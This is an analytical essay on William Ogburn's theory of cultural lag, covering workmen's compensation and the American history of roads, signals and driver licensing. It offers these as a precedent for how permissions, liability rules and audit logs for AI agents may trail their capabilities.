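# Ogburn's automobile lag as a precedent for AI agents: will permissions, liability rules and logs trail capability?

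## Ogburn's theory of cultural lag and how he measured a lag

Cultural lag is the delay between a change in one part of a society's culture, usually its technology, and the adjustment of the laws, customs and institutions that depend on it. The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn (1886–1959) introduced the idea in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). Its best-known example is the automobile, which became faster while roads stayed much the same. AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks by operating other programs and accounts, may be following the same course. They are gaining access to email, files and payments while the permission systems, liability rules and activity records meant to govern them are still unfinished. How useful the car is as a precedent for agents depends partly on what Ogburn meant by a lag and how he measured its length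 in years.

Ogburn was a statistician as well as a theorist. He worked at Columbia and Chicago, served as president of the American Statistical Association, and directed President Hoover's Research Committee on Social Trends, according to *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a study of his work on technology. This background shows in his theory, for which he wanted dates and quantities, and he was fairly candid about where he could not get them.

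### Material culture and adaptive culture

Ogburn used "culture" to mean the whole social heritage into which a child is born, including physical objects. Houses, factories, machines, raw materials and manufactured goods make up the material culture. People develop ways of using these objects, from techniques for handling tools to customs, laws and governments. Ogburn called the part of this non-material culture that adjusts to material conditions the "adaptive culture". Some of it is wholly adaptive, such as the rules for handling technical appliances. The family is only partly adaptive, because it changes when work moves from the farm to the factory but some of its other functions continue as before.

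In 1922, Ogburn argued that changes in material conditions require changes in the adaptive culture, and that these come late, sometimes by many years. In the meantime, the old rule stays in place and fits badly. Ogburn treated fit as a matter of degree. The old rule may still work to some extent, but it suited the old conditions better than it suits the new ones, and some other rule would suit the new ones better.

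Ogburn's first example was American forestry. Early settlers had more trees than they could use, and cutting freely made sense for a small population that needed farmland. By the later nineteenth century the population, railways and industry had grown and the forests were disappearing, but the cutting continued as before. Ogburn drew this as two lines, one for the condition of the forests and one for the policy towards them, each of which changes at some date. Point a is when conditions had changed enough to need a new rule, point b is when the new rule was in general force, and the lag is the time between them. For forestry he put b no earlier than 1904, when by his account the first National Conservation Congress met. Point a, which he described as the time "when we should have started the conservation movement", was harder for him to date. He settled on roughly 1875, which made the lag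 at least 25 years.

Ogburn thought that in modern times technology usually changed before the rest of culture. He argued that people adopted steam power because it saved effort and made money, not to suit a religious doctrine or a form of social organisation, and that the growth of cities and the changed position of women came afterwards. But he allowed that religion or science could change first and material things follow. *Cultural Lag*, a paper by Brinkman and Brinkman relating Ogburn to the economist Thorstein Veblen, quotes a more general statement from later in Ogburn's life, that the part which changes first may be "technological, economic, ideological, or anything else".

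Summaries of the theory often include a four-step sequence of invention, accumulation, diffusion and adjustment. Some credit it to the 1922 book, but Godin places it in a chapter that Ogburn added to the 1950 edition. *William Fielding Ogburn*, an obituary by the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan for the Society for the History of Technology, gives the chapter's title as "Social Evolution, Re-considered". In this sequence, an invention is a new combination of existing things, and it can be social as well as mechanical, so the alphabet and the League of Nations both count. Inventions accumulate because a society adds more than it discards, and they accumulate faster and faster because each addition increases the number of possible combinations. Diffusion is their spread from the place of origin to other places. Adjustment is the response elsewhere in the culture, and lag is the delay before that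 response. If inventions do multiply in this way, new lags will keep appearing as old ones end.

Godin points out that Ogburn never studied how inventions spread, who takes them up or why. This is a weak point in the theory. The date of need depends on diffusion, because a machine that exists only in a workshop does not yet require a law.

### What Ogburn said about cars and roads

Ogburn's 1922 book does not use the automobile as a worked example of lag. Besides forestry and accident law, Ogburn discussed the general property tax, the family, American foreign relations, trade unions, legislatures elected by locality, and the Hopi of Arizona, who still lived on top of steep mesas some fifty years after the danger of attack had passed. Those chapters mention gasoline in a discussion of new sources of power, which is about as close as they come to the car.

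Ogburn introduced the car example in a short 1957 essay, "Cultural Lag as Theory", which Duncan reprinted in a 1964 collection. The essay also contains his tidiest definition, which Godin quotes: a lag occurs when one of two related parts of culture "changes before or in greater degree than the other part does", so that the two fit less well than they used to. This definition requires an earlier period of better fit. According to Briggle and Mitcham's encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, Ogburn applied it to road building, which took some time to adapt to cars that could travel much faster than horses or older cars.

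Ogburn's example is much narrower than the textbook version, in which the car catches a whole society unprepared. It pairs one property of the car, its speed, with one adjustment, the building of roads. It also compares newer cars with older ones. If rising speeds caused the problem, the need for new roads arose some time after the car was introduced, when later models became too fast for roads that earlier ones could handle. The example doesn't cover driver licensing, liability for crashes or crash records, so each needs its own evidence, as does the history of the roads themselves.

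In an earlier passage, written in 1941 and quoted by Godin, Ogburn said that one person driving through a city has "no particular social effect". Where tens of thousands of cars cross in both directions at a junction, there are injuries, and these call for some organised response. So a lag begins when use is heavy enough to do harm. Counting from the date of invention would make almost any lag look longer than it was.

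### The test case: accidents at work

Ogburn worked through one case in full, the law on injuries to workers in the United States, and it is a better guide to his method than the car. The adjustment was workmen's compensation, under which an injured worker receives a set payment based on the injury without having to sue the employer and prove fault.

Ogburn set out his method in advance. He would describe the old material conditions, the old rule and how well they fitted, and then do the same for the new conditions and the new rule. He would have to show that the old rule fitted the new conditions worse than it had fitted the old ones, and worse than the new rule did. He would look for the two dates only after showing this.

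Before machine industry, most work was farming or handicraft, tools were simple and accidents were few. The common law of negligence made the person at fault pay. Ogburn gives the example of a vicious bull that gets loose and gores a man, and he thought the law reasonable for its time. Industry then changed the number and kind of injuries, while the courts made it harder for injured workers to recover damages. From 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, employers began to win cases with a set of defences. Workers were held to have accepted the ordinary risks of the job, and they could not recover if their own carelessness had contributed to the injury or a fellow employee's negligence had caused it. Together, these defences left employers liable for very few injuries.

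For the new conditions, Ogburn used 1913 estimates of about 25,000 deaths a year in American industry and 700,000 injuries that disabled someone for four weeks or longer. Lawsuits were a poor remedy. An Illinois commission found that only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation had it within two years, and legal expenses took between 10 and 50 per cent of what the courts awarded. Compensation laws made payment almost automatic. They also seemed to prevent accidents, since an employer who pays for injuries has a reason to reduce them. In a group of iron and steel plants, accident frequency fell by about half in the years after 1912. Ogburn noted, however, that compensation was not the only cause of safety work and that national records were too poor to prove a general decline.

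Point b was easy to date. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910. Maryland had passed a limited one in 1902 and Montana another in 1909, but courts struck down both as unconstitutional, along with New York's general act of 1910. The number of states with a law in force then rose from five at the beginning of 1912 to 22 by 1915 and 42 by 1921. By the end of 1915 every highly industrialised state except Pennsylvania and Delaware was covered, and Ogburn took 1915, give or take two or three years, as the date of general adjustment. Using the date of the first statute instead would have cut more than a decade from the lag, and using the last state's would have added several years.

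Point a was harder to establish, because nobody had counted industrial accidents in the nineteenth century. Ogburn estimated them from employment. The 1870 census showed about 3.5 million men in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. From the 1913 figures, after removing farmers, soldiers and some other groups, he worked out a death rate of roughly one per thousand for such workers, which gives 3,500 deaths in 1870. Figures for 1917 suggested that for every death there were about 30 injuries lasting four weeks or more and about 100 shorter ones, so 1870 would also have seen some 100,000 longer injuries and 350,000 shorter ones. Even if the true rates were half as high, he argued, there were enough accidents in 1870 to justify a compensation law. At the same rates, the forty years to 1910 would have seen 300,000 deaths, 9 million long disabilities and 30 million short ones.

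Ogburn acknowledged that he had projected those totals from a twentieth-century rate, and added that the earlier rates may have been higher. His starting date is also uncertain. He used 1870 because it was the first year with comparable occupational statistics, so the date partly reflects when the data became available as well as when the accidents occurred. He then considered how much earlier the need might have arisen. In 1840 the country had under 3,000 miles of railway and mined less than 2 million tons of coal, and the first American case on the fellow-employee defence came in 1841. He concluded that the need arose somewhere between 1850 and 1870, which is 45 to 65 years before 1915, and he rounded the lag to "about a half-century".

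In 1885 Alabama modified the employers' defences, following a British act of 1880, and six more states made similar changes over the next 22 years. Twenty states weakened or abolished the fellow-employee rule for railways, nearly all of them after 1900. Ogburn checked whether these reforms had solved the problem, since the lag would then have ended earlier, and found that they had not. In a New York study of 902 accidents, 44 per cent of the injured received nothing, not even medical expenses. After the state passed an employers' liability law, insurers there were paying in about one in eight reported injuries. Ogburn's check is one of the strengths of the case, because a history of a lag can easily leave out partial reforms made between its start and end.

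A remedy was also known for much of that time. Germany had a compensation plan in 1884. Austria, Britain, France and several other countries followed before 1900, and the United States was among the last of the larger Western nations to act. Ogburn concluded that ignorance of the solution did not cause the American delay. His figures also let us divide the delay into two periods, which he did not do. For the 14 to 34 years between 1850–70 and 1884, Americans had no such law to copy, at least among those he lists. They could have copied one during the remaining 31 years, from 1884 to 1915. The single figure of half a century combines two different problems, how long it took to invent a remedy and how long it took to get it adopted.

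### Why adjustment is slow, and when it need not be

Ogburn gave six reasons for lag and did not try to rank them by importance. One is a scarcity of invention in the adaptive culture itself. American cities outgrew their forms of government, and for a long time nobody came up with better ones. He thought the commission form of city government was invented almost by accident. Another reason is what he called mechanical obstacles to the spread of an invention that already exists. Most state legislatures of his day met only every second year, often for short sessions, which alone slowed any reform that had to pass through all of them. He also describes a subway company that tried to make passengers board by the end doors and leave by the centre ones, but gave up, partly because too many habits had to change.

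His third reason, the heterogeneity of society, probably did more to delay compensation. Workers in dangerous trades felt the need for it, but the legislators who had to pass the law also represented people who would bear the cost and see no particular benefit. Ogburn thought a society made up entirely of workers liable to injury would have acted much sooner.

An institution's distance from the technology also affects how quickly it adapts. Corporations and trusts are close to industry and reorganise quickly when it changes. City government is further away, and a general philosophy such as laissez-faire is further still, so they respond more slowly. Ties to other institutions also slow change, because a rule may have to fit several things at once, and if only one of them has changed, the others keep the rule as it is. Free exploitation was a bad policy for forests by 1880 or so, but it still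 seemed a good policy for business in general, which made it hard to give up for forests alone. Finally, group valuations slow change. People come to feel that their established ways are right, so they resist changing them even when the original reason for a practice has gone. Ogburn's examples include monogamy, individualism and the United States Constitution.

This explanation is incomplete because it lists six causes without weighting them, so a historian could use it to explain nearly any delay in hindsight. But the list does help us ask, for a particular delay, whether a remedy existed, who would have paid for it and what else depended on the old rule. These questions can be answered in the compensation case, and the answers give reason to doubt the common idea that law is slow simply because legislators do not understand machines.

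Ogburn did not think lag was inevitable, and he said his claim was not a universal rule. He wrote that people might conceivably work out an adaptation before the material change and apply it at practically the same time, though this would take "a very high degree of planning, prediction and control". He spent much of his later career trying to provide some of these. In 1933 he and his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan estimated that the median interval between the origin of an invention and its readiness for commerce was 33 years. In a 1937 government report, which Godin calls the first exercise in technological forecasting in the United States, Ogburn argued that the interval between first development and full use was long enough "to permit time for study and planning". The slow arrival of a technology might therefore give people time to shorten the lag in adapting to it, though a shorter interval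 would leave them less time.

### Objections to the idea of lag

Sociologists were attacking the concept by the 1930s, and Godin says Ogburn had to defend it for the rest of his life. Much of the criticism concerns point a. In a 1938 review of the hypothesis, John H. Mueller complained that people applied "lag" to things that cannot be compared and to gaps in time that cannot be measured. C. Wright Mills went further in *The Sociological Imagination* (1959): "Judgments are thus disguised as statements about a time sequence." Saying that a law lags means that someone ought to have changed it by now, which is an opinion about policy, but the language of early and late makes it sound like a measurement. Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, thinks the concept appealed to social scientists partly because it let them take sides on current issues while appearing impartial.

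The compensation case shows how much the finding of a lag depends on the judgement. A mill owner in 1880 who believed that workers accept the risks of a job along with its wages would have seen nothing out of date in the common law, and so would have found no lag in the same accidents and statutes. Ogburn's date holds only for someone who agrees that workers should not bear the whole cost of industrial injuries. He argued for this because wages left little room for saving and the injuries came largely from the nature of modern industry. Mills's word "disguised" is therefore a little unfair to the 1922 book, where Ogburn states the "should" openly. The word fits much better when someone claims that law lags behind technology without giving a standard or a date.

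Osborne (2023), in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, calls the hypothesis unmeasurable, unfalsifiable and non-replicable, and objects to its selective bias and built-in assumption of progress, among other things. Ogburn's own text gives some support to the charge of selective bias. He granted that adaptation can come first but said he would analyze only cases where it did not, so all eight of his examples are lags. They may show that lags happen, and that one lasted about half a century, but they cannot show how often law arrives late, because he did not collect cases where it arrived on time.

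Ogburn also conceded that lags are hard to measure. He wrote that perfect fit and complete misfit are both rare, and that whether a rule has become less suitable is often a matter of argument and opinion. Many changes are gradual, so the start and end of a lag are unclear. He noticed that an existing rule starts to look late as soon as somebody thinks of a better one. Not every proposed reform is an improvement, and a proposal does not prove a lag. He still held that a lag with an unclear start and end is no less real. That seems right for industrial accidents, but much less obvious for a case like his complaint about legislatures elected by locality, where he could not say what should replace them.

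Brinkman and Brinkman (1997) defend the concept in *Cultural lag*, after reviewing the points for and against it. They quote the charge that a theory with lags in it can be made to agree with "virtually any configuration" of facts. They reply that lag describes a relationship between parts of a culture and is therefore a theory, as Ogburn had insisted, and that it helps to identify and explain social problems and to anticipate new ones. This answers the complaint that "cultural lag" is only a label. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the theory can fit almost any facts, since a theory can be useful for spotting problems and still be very hard to refute. The compensation study is a better defence, because a reader can dispute its accident rate, its choice of 1915 or its standard of fairness and see how the answer changes.

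Although the word "lag" implies that institutions should speed up, Briggle and Mitcham argue that the slower part of a culture doesn't have to catch up, and that people can choose to slow or redirect the faster part instead. According to Brinkman and Brinkman, Mills thought that technology itself could lag where entrenched interests controlled the patents. Ogburn's own view was less one-sided than his term suggests. The report of the Hoover committee whose research he directed recommended "slowing up the changes which occur too rapidly" as well as speeding up the ones that lagged.

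### What the terms mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Its tools are the outside programs, services and accounts it can operate. Suppose a company uses an agent to book travel for its staff. The company is the deployer, and whoever built the system is the developer. Delegation is the act of giving the agent authority to book on the company's behalf, in a form that an airline or a bank can check. A permission is a technical or legal limit on what the agent may do. For example, the company might let it use only certain calendars and one payment card, for certain employees, up to a set sum, until the end of the month. Liability is the legal duty to pay if the agent buys forty non-refundable tickets instead of four, and the rules that decide whether the deployer, the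 developer or someone else bears the loss. An audit log is a record of the agent's actions complete enough for another person to reconstruct what happened and on whose authority. In Ogburn's scheme, the agent is part of the material culture, his term for technology in general. The limits, rules and record-keeping around it are part of the adaptive culture, even when they are software.

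## Roads and traffic signals, 1900 to 1956

In Ogburn's car example, cars became faster while roads changed more slowly, and American records are good enough to date both changes roughly. Motor vehicle registrations grew from 8,000 in 1900 to 198,400 in 1908, 3.6 million in 1916 and 26.7 million in 1930, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900–1995* (1997). Officials estimated some of the early figures because state records had gaps, but the growth is so large that this hardly matters.

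Federal officials first counted the country's roads in 1904, sending about 60,000 letters and spending more than two years tabulating the replies, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026). They found 2.15 million miles of public road outside the towns, 7 per cent of it improved, usually with gravel. The surfaced share reached 10.5 per cent in 1914 and 13.2 per cent at the end of 1921, according to the highway engineer Andrew Anderson's *Rural Highway Mileage, Income, and Expenditures, 1921 and 1922* (1925). Between 1904 and 1921 the number of vehicles grew about 190 times, while surfaced mileage grew two and a half times.

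The table also shows how heavily people used the roads, calculated as the distance all vehicles traveled in a year divided by the total length of roads and streets. Both figures come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Chart VMT-421*. The surfacing figures for 1941 and 1955 come from the Bureau of Public Roads' *Highway Statistics, Summary to 1955* (1957).

| Year | Registered motor vehicles | Average motor vehicles per day on a mile of road | Rural roads with a surface |
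|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 55,290 | fewer than 1 | 7% |
| 1914 | 1.8 million | 14 | 10.5% |
| 1921 | 10.5 million | 48 | 13% |
| 1941 | 34.9 million | 276 | 46% |
| 1955 | 62.7 million | 485 | 64% |

"Surfaced" here includes gravel and mixtures of sand and clay. At the beginning of 1922 only 25,610 miles, less than 1 per cent of rural roads, had a pavement such as concrete, brick or asphalt. *Public Road and Street Length, 1941–1995* (1997), which uses a stricter definition that excludes plain gravel, counts about 15 per cent of rural mileage as paved in 1941 and 26 per cent in 1956.

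These percentages overstate the delay. Nearly half of rural mileage was still unpaved in 1995, but few people would call that a lag, because a farm lane with a handful of cars a day doesn't need concrete. The main roads are a better test. According to the Bureau of Public Roads, 81 per cent of state highway mileage had some kind of surface by 1941, and 93 per cent by 1955.

### Why old roads were dangerous at speed

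Drivers need to see far enough ahead to stop. The distance they cover while reacting grows in proportion to their speed, and their braking distance grows with its square. Suppose a driver takes a second and a half to react and has modest brakes, which slow the vehicle by 10 feet per second every second. At 10 miles an hour the vehicle stops in about 33 feet, but at 40 it needs about 260. If a bank or hedge on a bend cuts the view to 100 feet, only the slower driver can stop in time for a cart around the corner. The sideways grip a vehicle needs on a curve also grows with the square of speed, so the same bend takes sixteen times as much grip at 40 as at 10.

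Crossings have a similar problem. Someone who takes four seconds to cross a road needs to see a carriage travelling at 10 miles an hour from about 60 feet away. For a car at 40 miles an hour, the distance is about 235 feet. A junction with buildings close to its corners could be safe for decades and then become dangerous as vehicles got faster, even if nobody altered it.

The early history of roads and speed limits is close to what Ogburn described. At first bad roads kept cars slow. In 1901 a test driver took a new Oldsmobile 820 miles from Detroit to New York on very muddy roads and averaged 14 miles an hour, according to the historian James Flink's *The Car Culture* (1975). By 1906 most states had set limits of 20 to 25 miles an hour on the open highway. Flink thinks these speeds were "the very limit of safety" on narrow, winding dirt roads full of horse traffic. State legislatures then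 relaxed the limits as more people bought cars.

During the First World War, heavy trucks badly damaged highways that had no load limits. Road builders therefore had to deal with weight and volume as well as speed, and they widened and straightened roads and replaced light, narrow bridges. Rebuilding often removed so many curves that the new road was shorter than the old one.

### What the death rate can show

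In the early 1920s, American traffic killed more than 20 people for every 100 million miles driven. By the mid-1950s the rate was about 6. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a provisional rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic in 2025. At 20 deaths per 100 million miles, the same amount of driving would have killed about 660,000.

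The earliest death rates per mile are rough because nobody measured how far people drove. Anderson estimated 48 billion vehicle-miles for 1922 from gasoline consumption, while the later federal series gives nearly 68 billion. For the same number of deaths, Anderson's estimate gives a rate about 40 per cent higher. The trend is still clear, though its direction depends on the measure. Between 1921 and 1930 deaths per mile fell, but total deaths more than doubled because driving nearly quadrupled.

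Better roads account for some of the fall in the national death rate. Divided highways without crossings separate opposing traffic and remove the conflicts at junctions, and they have lower death rates than ordinary roads. But over the same century, manufacturers improved brakes, glass and car bodies and fitted seat belts, states acted against drunk driving, and doctors got better at saving the injured. Drivers also became more experienced, and fewer people walked along busy roads. The national rate reflects all these changes, so it can't show how much of the fall came from closing the gap between cars and roads.

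Officials have reasons to favour some explanations over others. NHTSA's press release on the 2025 figures, *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, credits work with the police and a crackdown on unqualified truck drivers, among other things. But the run of quarterly declines began in the second quarter of 2022, so measures taken in 2025 could explain only the latest part of it.

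### Signals and signs

Making traffic take turns at a junction is cheaper than rebuilding it. In 1868, London authorities put up a gas-lit signal outside Parliament to control horse traffic, but it exploded within weeks. In the United States, a Salt Lake City policeman named Lester Wire built an electric signal in 1912. Cleveland installed a better-known one in August 1914, with red and green lights that an officer worked from a booth. The country had about 1.8 million vehicles that year, so electric signals arrived fairly early in the spread of the car.

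Agreement on what signals and signs meant took longer. Cities and motor clubs put up their own, and a driver on a long trip could meet several systems. By the late 1920s, rural roads and city streets had separate national guides. The first manual to cover both, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, appeared in 1935, 21 years after the Cleveland signal, when Americans had 26.5 million vehicles. States and cities still had to adopt it.

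A city can get most of the benefit of a signal on its own, but a standard is useful only if other places follow it. The long gap between the first signal and the manual therefore had little to do with technical difficulty, since making stop signs look the same in Ohio and Indiana required no new invention.

### Who paid, and what held up the work

Roads were a local matter in 1904, when the states spent only $2.6 million of the nearly $80 million that went on them, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA By Day*. About a quarter of road income was statute labour, an old arrangement in which local people paid their road tax by working on the roads. Anderson called it "always inefficient and unsatisfactory". It suited a track that served the farms along it but was a poor way to build a highway for people passing through from another county.

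The Federal Aid Road Act of 1916 offered matching money, divided by a formula, to states that had a highway department. After the United States entered the war in 1917, road building lost men, materials and equipment. The Federal Highway Act of 1921 concentrated the aid on no more than 7 per cent of each state's roads, which had to connect with those of neighbouring states. Officials had approved systems for all 48 states by November 1923, and uniform route numbers followed in 1926. Congress and the states chose the most important roads instead of trying to improve all three million miles, and that choice probably helped motorists as much as the money did.

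Motorists at first supplied a small share of road funds. In 1921, vehicle fees and gasoline taxes provided under 11 per cent of the money for rural roads, while bonds provided 38 per cent and general taxes 36 per cent. By Anderson's account, motorists paid about $299 million in special taxes and fees that year, but only about $123 million went directly into road funds. The federal government alone collected $116 million in taxes on cars, tires and parts and returned less than half as much in road aid. Roads were therefore short of money partly because motorists' taxes went to other uses.

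Oregon passed the first gasoline tax in February 1919, to maintain its state highways. The tax charged people roughly according to how much they drove, so revenue grew with traffic. Thirty-six states had a gasoline tax by October 1923, and all states had one by 1929. Congress added a federal tax of one cent a gallon in 1932. Some states spent motoring revenue on other things during the Depression, so in 1934 Congress withheld road aid from those that did. The same act let states spend a little of their aid on surveys, which for the first time recorded in detail where traffic went and what it weighed. These surveys were the basis for two federal reports, in 1939 and 1944, on a national network of fast roads.

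Congress approved an interstate highway network in 1944 but gave it no dedicated funding. Under the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956, the federal government would pay 90 per cent of the cost of about 41,000 miles of interstate from a Highway Trust Fund financed by fuel and other motoring taxes. In 2024 the interstates made up just over 1 per cent of American road mileage and carried about a quarter of all driving.

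Several of Ogburn's causes of lag fit this history. Scarcity of invention explains part of the lag. Engineers already knew how to build a hard road, but states lacked a way to pay for it. After Oregon found one, the other states adopted it within ten years, despite the infrequent legislative sessions that Ogburn complained about. The obstacles he called mechanical were also serious. Thousands of counties, townships and districts looked after the roads, and in 1921 most of them still reported to no central authority and had no complete maps or records.

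The public's mixed interests, which Ogburn called "heterogeneity", probably mattered most before 1910. Early motorists were mostly well-off townspeople, while farmers paid local road taxes and put up with dust on their crops and houses. Flink dates the worst of the farmers' hostility to 1904–1906 and finds a growing rural market for cars after that. Voters who owned cars had a better reason to pay for roads. During the change from horses to cars, roads also had to serve both. Horses needed cobbles or another rough surface for a foothold, and the smooth asphalt that suited cars was too slippery for them. This is a literal example of Ogburn's point that ties to other parts of a culture can hold a rule in place. His six causes do not include the interruptions of two world wars.

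### Bad roads before the car

Americans were campaigning for better roads before they had cars. Cyclists in the League of American Wheelmen, together with bicycle makers such as Albert Pope, did much to start the Good Roads Movement in the 1880s and 1890s. The movement tried and failed to get a road inquiry through Congress in 1892, but a law passed the next year provided $10,000, and the new Office of Road Inquiry opened under General Roy Stone, with one clerk. Stone could collect and publish information, but under his instructions he could not design any system of road organisation, "however efficient or desirable it may be".

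Many rural roads were already poor for bicycles and loaded wagons before cars arrived. This is a problem for Ogburn's example, which depends on an earlier period when roads suited their traffic better. Some of the work that motorists wanted after 1910 was already overdue, so a count of unsurfaced miles partly measures neglect unrelated to cars. The cyclists' campaign also shortened the later delay. Stone's office became the Office of Public Roads, which carried out the 1904 census, and its successors ran the federal aid programme.

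### A contest over the street

In cities, the main question was who had the right to be in the road. The historian Peter Norton argues in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that before the 1920s most people regarded the street as a public place where pedestrians, playing children and streetcars all belonged. When cars began killing large numbers of people, many residents blamed the drivers and wanted cars slowed down. In Cincinnati in 1923, some 42,000 people signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and their allies campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it.

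In Norton's account, the threat of such laws led dealers, motor clubs and manufacturers to organise. They took "jaywalker", an insult for country people who didn't know how to behave in town, and popularised it as a name for people who crossed where they liked. They also supported safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the road. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that largely confined pedestrians on busy streets to crosswalks, and a national model ordinance spread similar rules from 1928. Pedestrians lost a freedom they were used to, and part of the burden of avoiding collisions moved from drivers to them.

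Flink describes a more welcoming American public, enthusiastic about cars from the start. In his account, even the groups that fought speeding said they had nothing against the car itself. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Flink's evidence comes mostly from before 1910 and relies on the motoring press, which had an interest in reporting enthusiasm, while Norton's main subject is the cities of the 1920s, when there were many more cars and many more deaths. Flink's finding that the early traffic laws usually followed the thinking of the automobile clubs, which lobbied hard for them, also supports Norton's case.

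The Cincinnati petitioners proposed a rule that would have adapted cars to the streets. Briggle and Mitcham had this kind of choice in mind when they said people can slow the faster part of a culture. Most histories of the lag count only changes that adapted streets to cars, so a finding of lag can leave out efforts like this one. If the petition had passed and worked, Cincinnati might have adjusted in 1923 without straightening its roads.

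### Dating the lag

The need for better roads, Ogburn's point a, can hardly date from as early as 1904. Anderson wrote that nobody then thought seriously of the car as a road problem, and that view was probably right, since the average mile of road carried less than one motor vehicle a day. The average was about 2 a day in 1908 and 25 in 1916. By 1912, with 944,000 vehicles registered, most members of Congress accepted that some federal aid was necessary. A date between 1908 and 1916 seems reasonable for the country as a whole, though it would be earlier in the big cities, which had most of the first cars, and later on the back roads.

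For the institutions, point b falls between 1923, when every state had an approved system of main roads, and 1929, when every state had a gasoline tax. The lag was therefore 7 to 21 years, much shorter than the half-century Ogburn found for workmen's compensation. The roads took longer. Anderson judged in 1925 that improvements had not kept pace with traffic and that two-thirds of rural mileage was little or no better than twenty years before. Since most state highways had a surface by 1941, basic surfacing of the main roads lagged by 9 to 33 years.

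Roads fit for sustained high speed need separate dates, and they are the closest match to Ogburn's own example. A report had made the case for a national network by 1939, and Congress passed an act to fund it in 1956. The lag was at least 17 years, because faster cars had created the need before the report, and most of the interstates had not been built when the act passed.

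## Number plates, driver licences and driving tests

Better roads made higher speeds safer but did not control who was driving. American states first made owners register their cars and display a number, so that police and witnesses could trace them. Later they required drivers to hold a licence, and later still to pass a test before getting one. These rules became the car's permission system, which set who could drive, in what kind of vehicle and for how long.

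| Step | First state | Median year | Vehicles in the country that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle registration | New York, 1901 | about 1906 | 108,000 |
| Driver licence | Massachusetts and Missouri, 1903 | 1931 | 26.1 million |
| Driving examination | Rhode Island, 1908 | 1937 | 30.1 million |

The median is the year by which at least half the jurisdictions had acted. The Federal Highway Administration's *Year in Which Motor Vehicles Were First Registered* (1997) gives the registration dates. A companion table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), gives the licence and examination dates and covers the fifty states and the District of Columbia.

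### Identifying the car

When a cart knocked someone down, a witness could often stop the driver, or at least recognise them, but a car could be out of sight before anyone reached the road. New York's 1901 law made owners put their initials on the back of the car, and Massachusetts issued the first state-made plates in 1903. According to Flink, the main purpose of registration was to identify speeders and reckless drivers, and motorists resented it at first. Registration was compulsory in 36 states by 1910.

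After about 1905 motorists came to favour higher registration fees, paid every year, partly because most states spent the money on roads. Many states had at first registered each car once, with no expiry date. New York switched to annual registration in 1910. Texas and South Carolina left registration to their counties until 1917.

A number plate identifies a vehicle's owner, who may not have been driving. It helps only after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't keep anyone off the road. But registering plates gave officials a list of vehicles, and states could later add other requirements to registration, such as proof of insurance.

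### Licences by post

The early driver licence was not much more demanding. In 1909, by Flink's count, twelve states and the District of Columbia required all drivers to have one, and seven more states required it only of professional chauffeurs. Officials usually asked only for a name, an address and an age, and took the applicant's word for which kind of car he could handle. Some required the form to be notarised, but in most of these places people could get a licence by mail. The state could use the licence to identify a driver and could take it away after an offence, but the licence was no evidence that the holder could steer or stop a car.

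Missouri licensed drivers for 49 years before it began examining them. It had 640 vehicles when it passed its licence law in 1903 and 1.3 million when examinations began in 1952. No other state took nearly as long. Vermont waited 21 years, Arizona 24 and Wisconsin 27, though Wisconsin had some local testing from 1937. The median gap between licence law and examination was five years, and eleven jurisdictions introduced both in the same year.

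States that passed licence laws later were quicker to add an examination. The median wait was 12 years among the 17 jurisdictions that had a licence law by the end of 1924, and between two and three years among the 34 that followed. The later states could copy a system that already worked elsewhere, so part of the early states' delay was the time it took to work out what a licence should involve.

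Even so, adoption was slow. Thirty-seven of the 51 jurisdictions licensed drivers at the end of 1935, but only 22 examined them. South Dakota was the last to do either, adopting a licence law in 1954 and an examination in 1959.

These dates are inexact because the sources disagree. The federal table has nine states licensing drivers by 1909, while Flink counts twelve, and the table dates the District of Columbia's law to 1925. Even if three of the states that the table lists as late had acted by 1909, the median year for licences would move only from 1931 to 1929.

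Giving a single date per state also leaves out partial measures. New York licensed chauffeurs from 1910 and all drivers in New York City from 1917, seven years before its statewide law. Oregon and Michigan also licensed chauffeurs first. Massachusetts examined chauffeurs from 1907 but other drivers only from 1920. Paid drivers were a smaller group than car owners and easier to regulate, although nothing suggests that owners drove more safely.

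### Counting vehicles as well as years

Measuring a lag in years gives every year equal weight, but the United States had almost 250 times as many vehicles in 1930 as in 1906. A year without a rule therefore exposed far more people at the end of the period than at the beginning. Counting vehicle-years, where one vehicle registered for one year counts as one, can account for this. Annual registrations from 1900 to 1930 add up to 239 million vehicle-years. About two thirds of them, 161 million, fell in the last seven years, which made up less than a quarter of the period.

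That total includes vehicles in states that already licensed drivers. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Registrations, by States, 1900* (1997) makes it possible to exclude them by counting each state's vehicles only for the years before its licence law.

| Vehicle-years, 1900–1930 | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 239.4 | 100% |
| In places with no licence law | 137.1 | 57% |
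| In places with no driving examination | 182.3 | 76% |

The correction makes the total much smaller, but 84 million of the 137 million vehicle-years without a licence law, or 61 per cent, still came at the end of the period, in 1924–1930.

New York is the biggest doubtful case, because the calculation treats the whole state as unlicensed until 1924. If every vehicle in the state had been in New York City from 1917, the unlicensed total would fall by 5 million, which would still leave 55 per cent.

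The state figures also show how a country can pass laws and still fall behind, which a count of statutes would miss. At the end of 1923, 16 jurisdictions had licence laws. By 1930 eight more had passed them, including New York. Over that period, the share of vehicles in places without a licence law fell from 64 to 45 per cent, but their number rose from about 9.7 million to 12.1 million. Ohio, Illinois and Texas alone had 4.8 million of the 1930 total.

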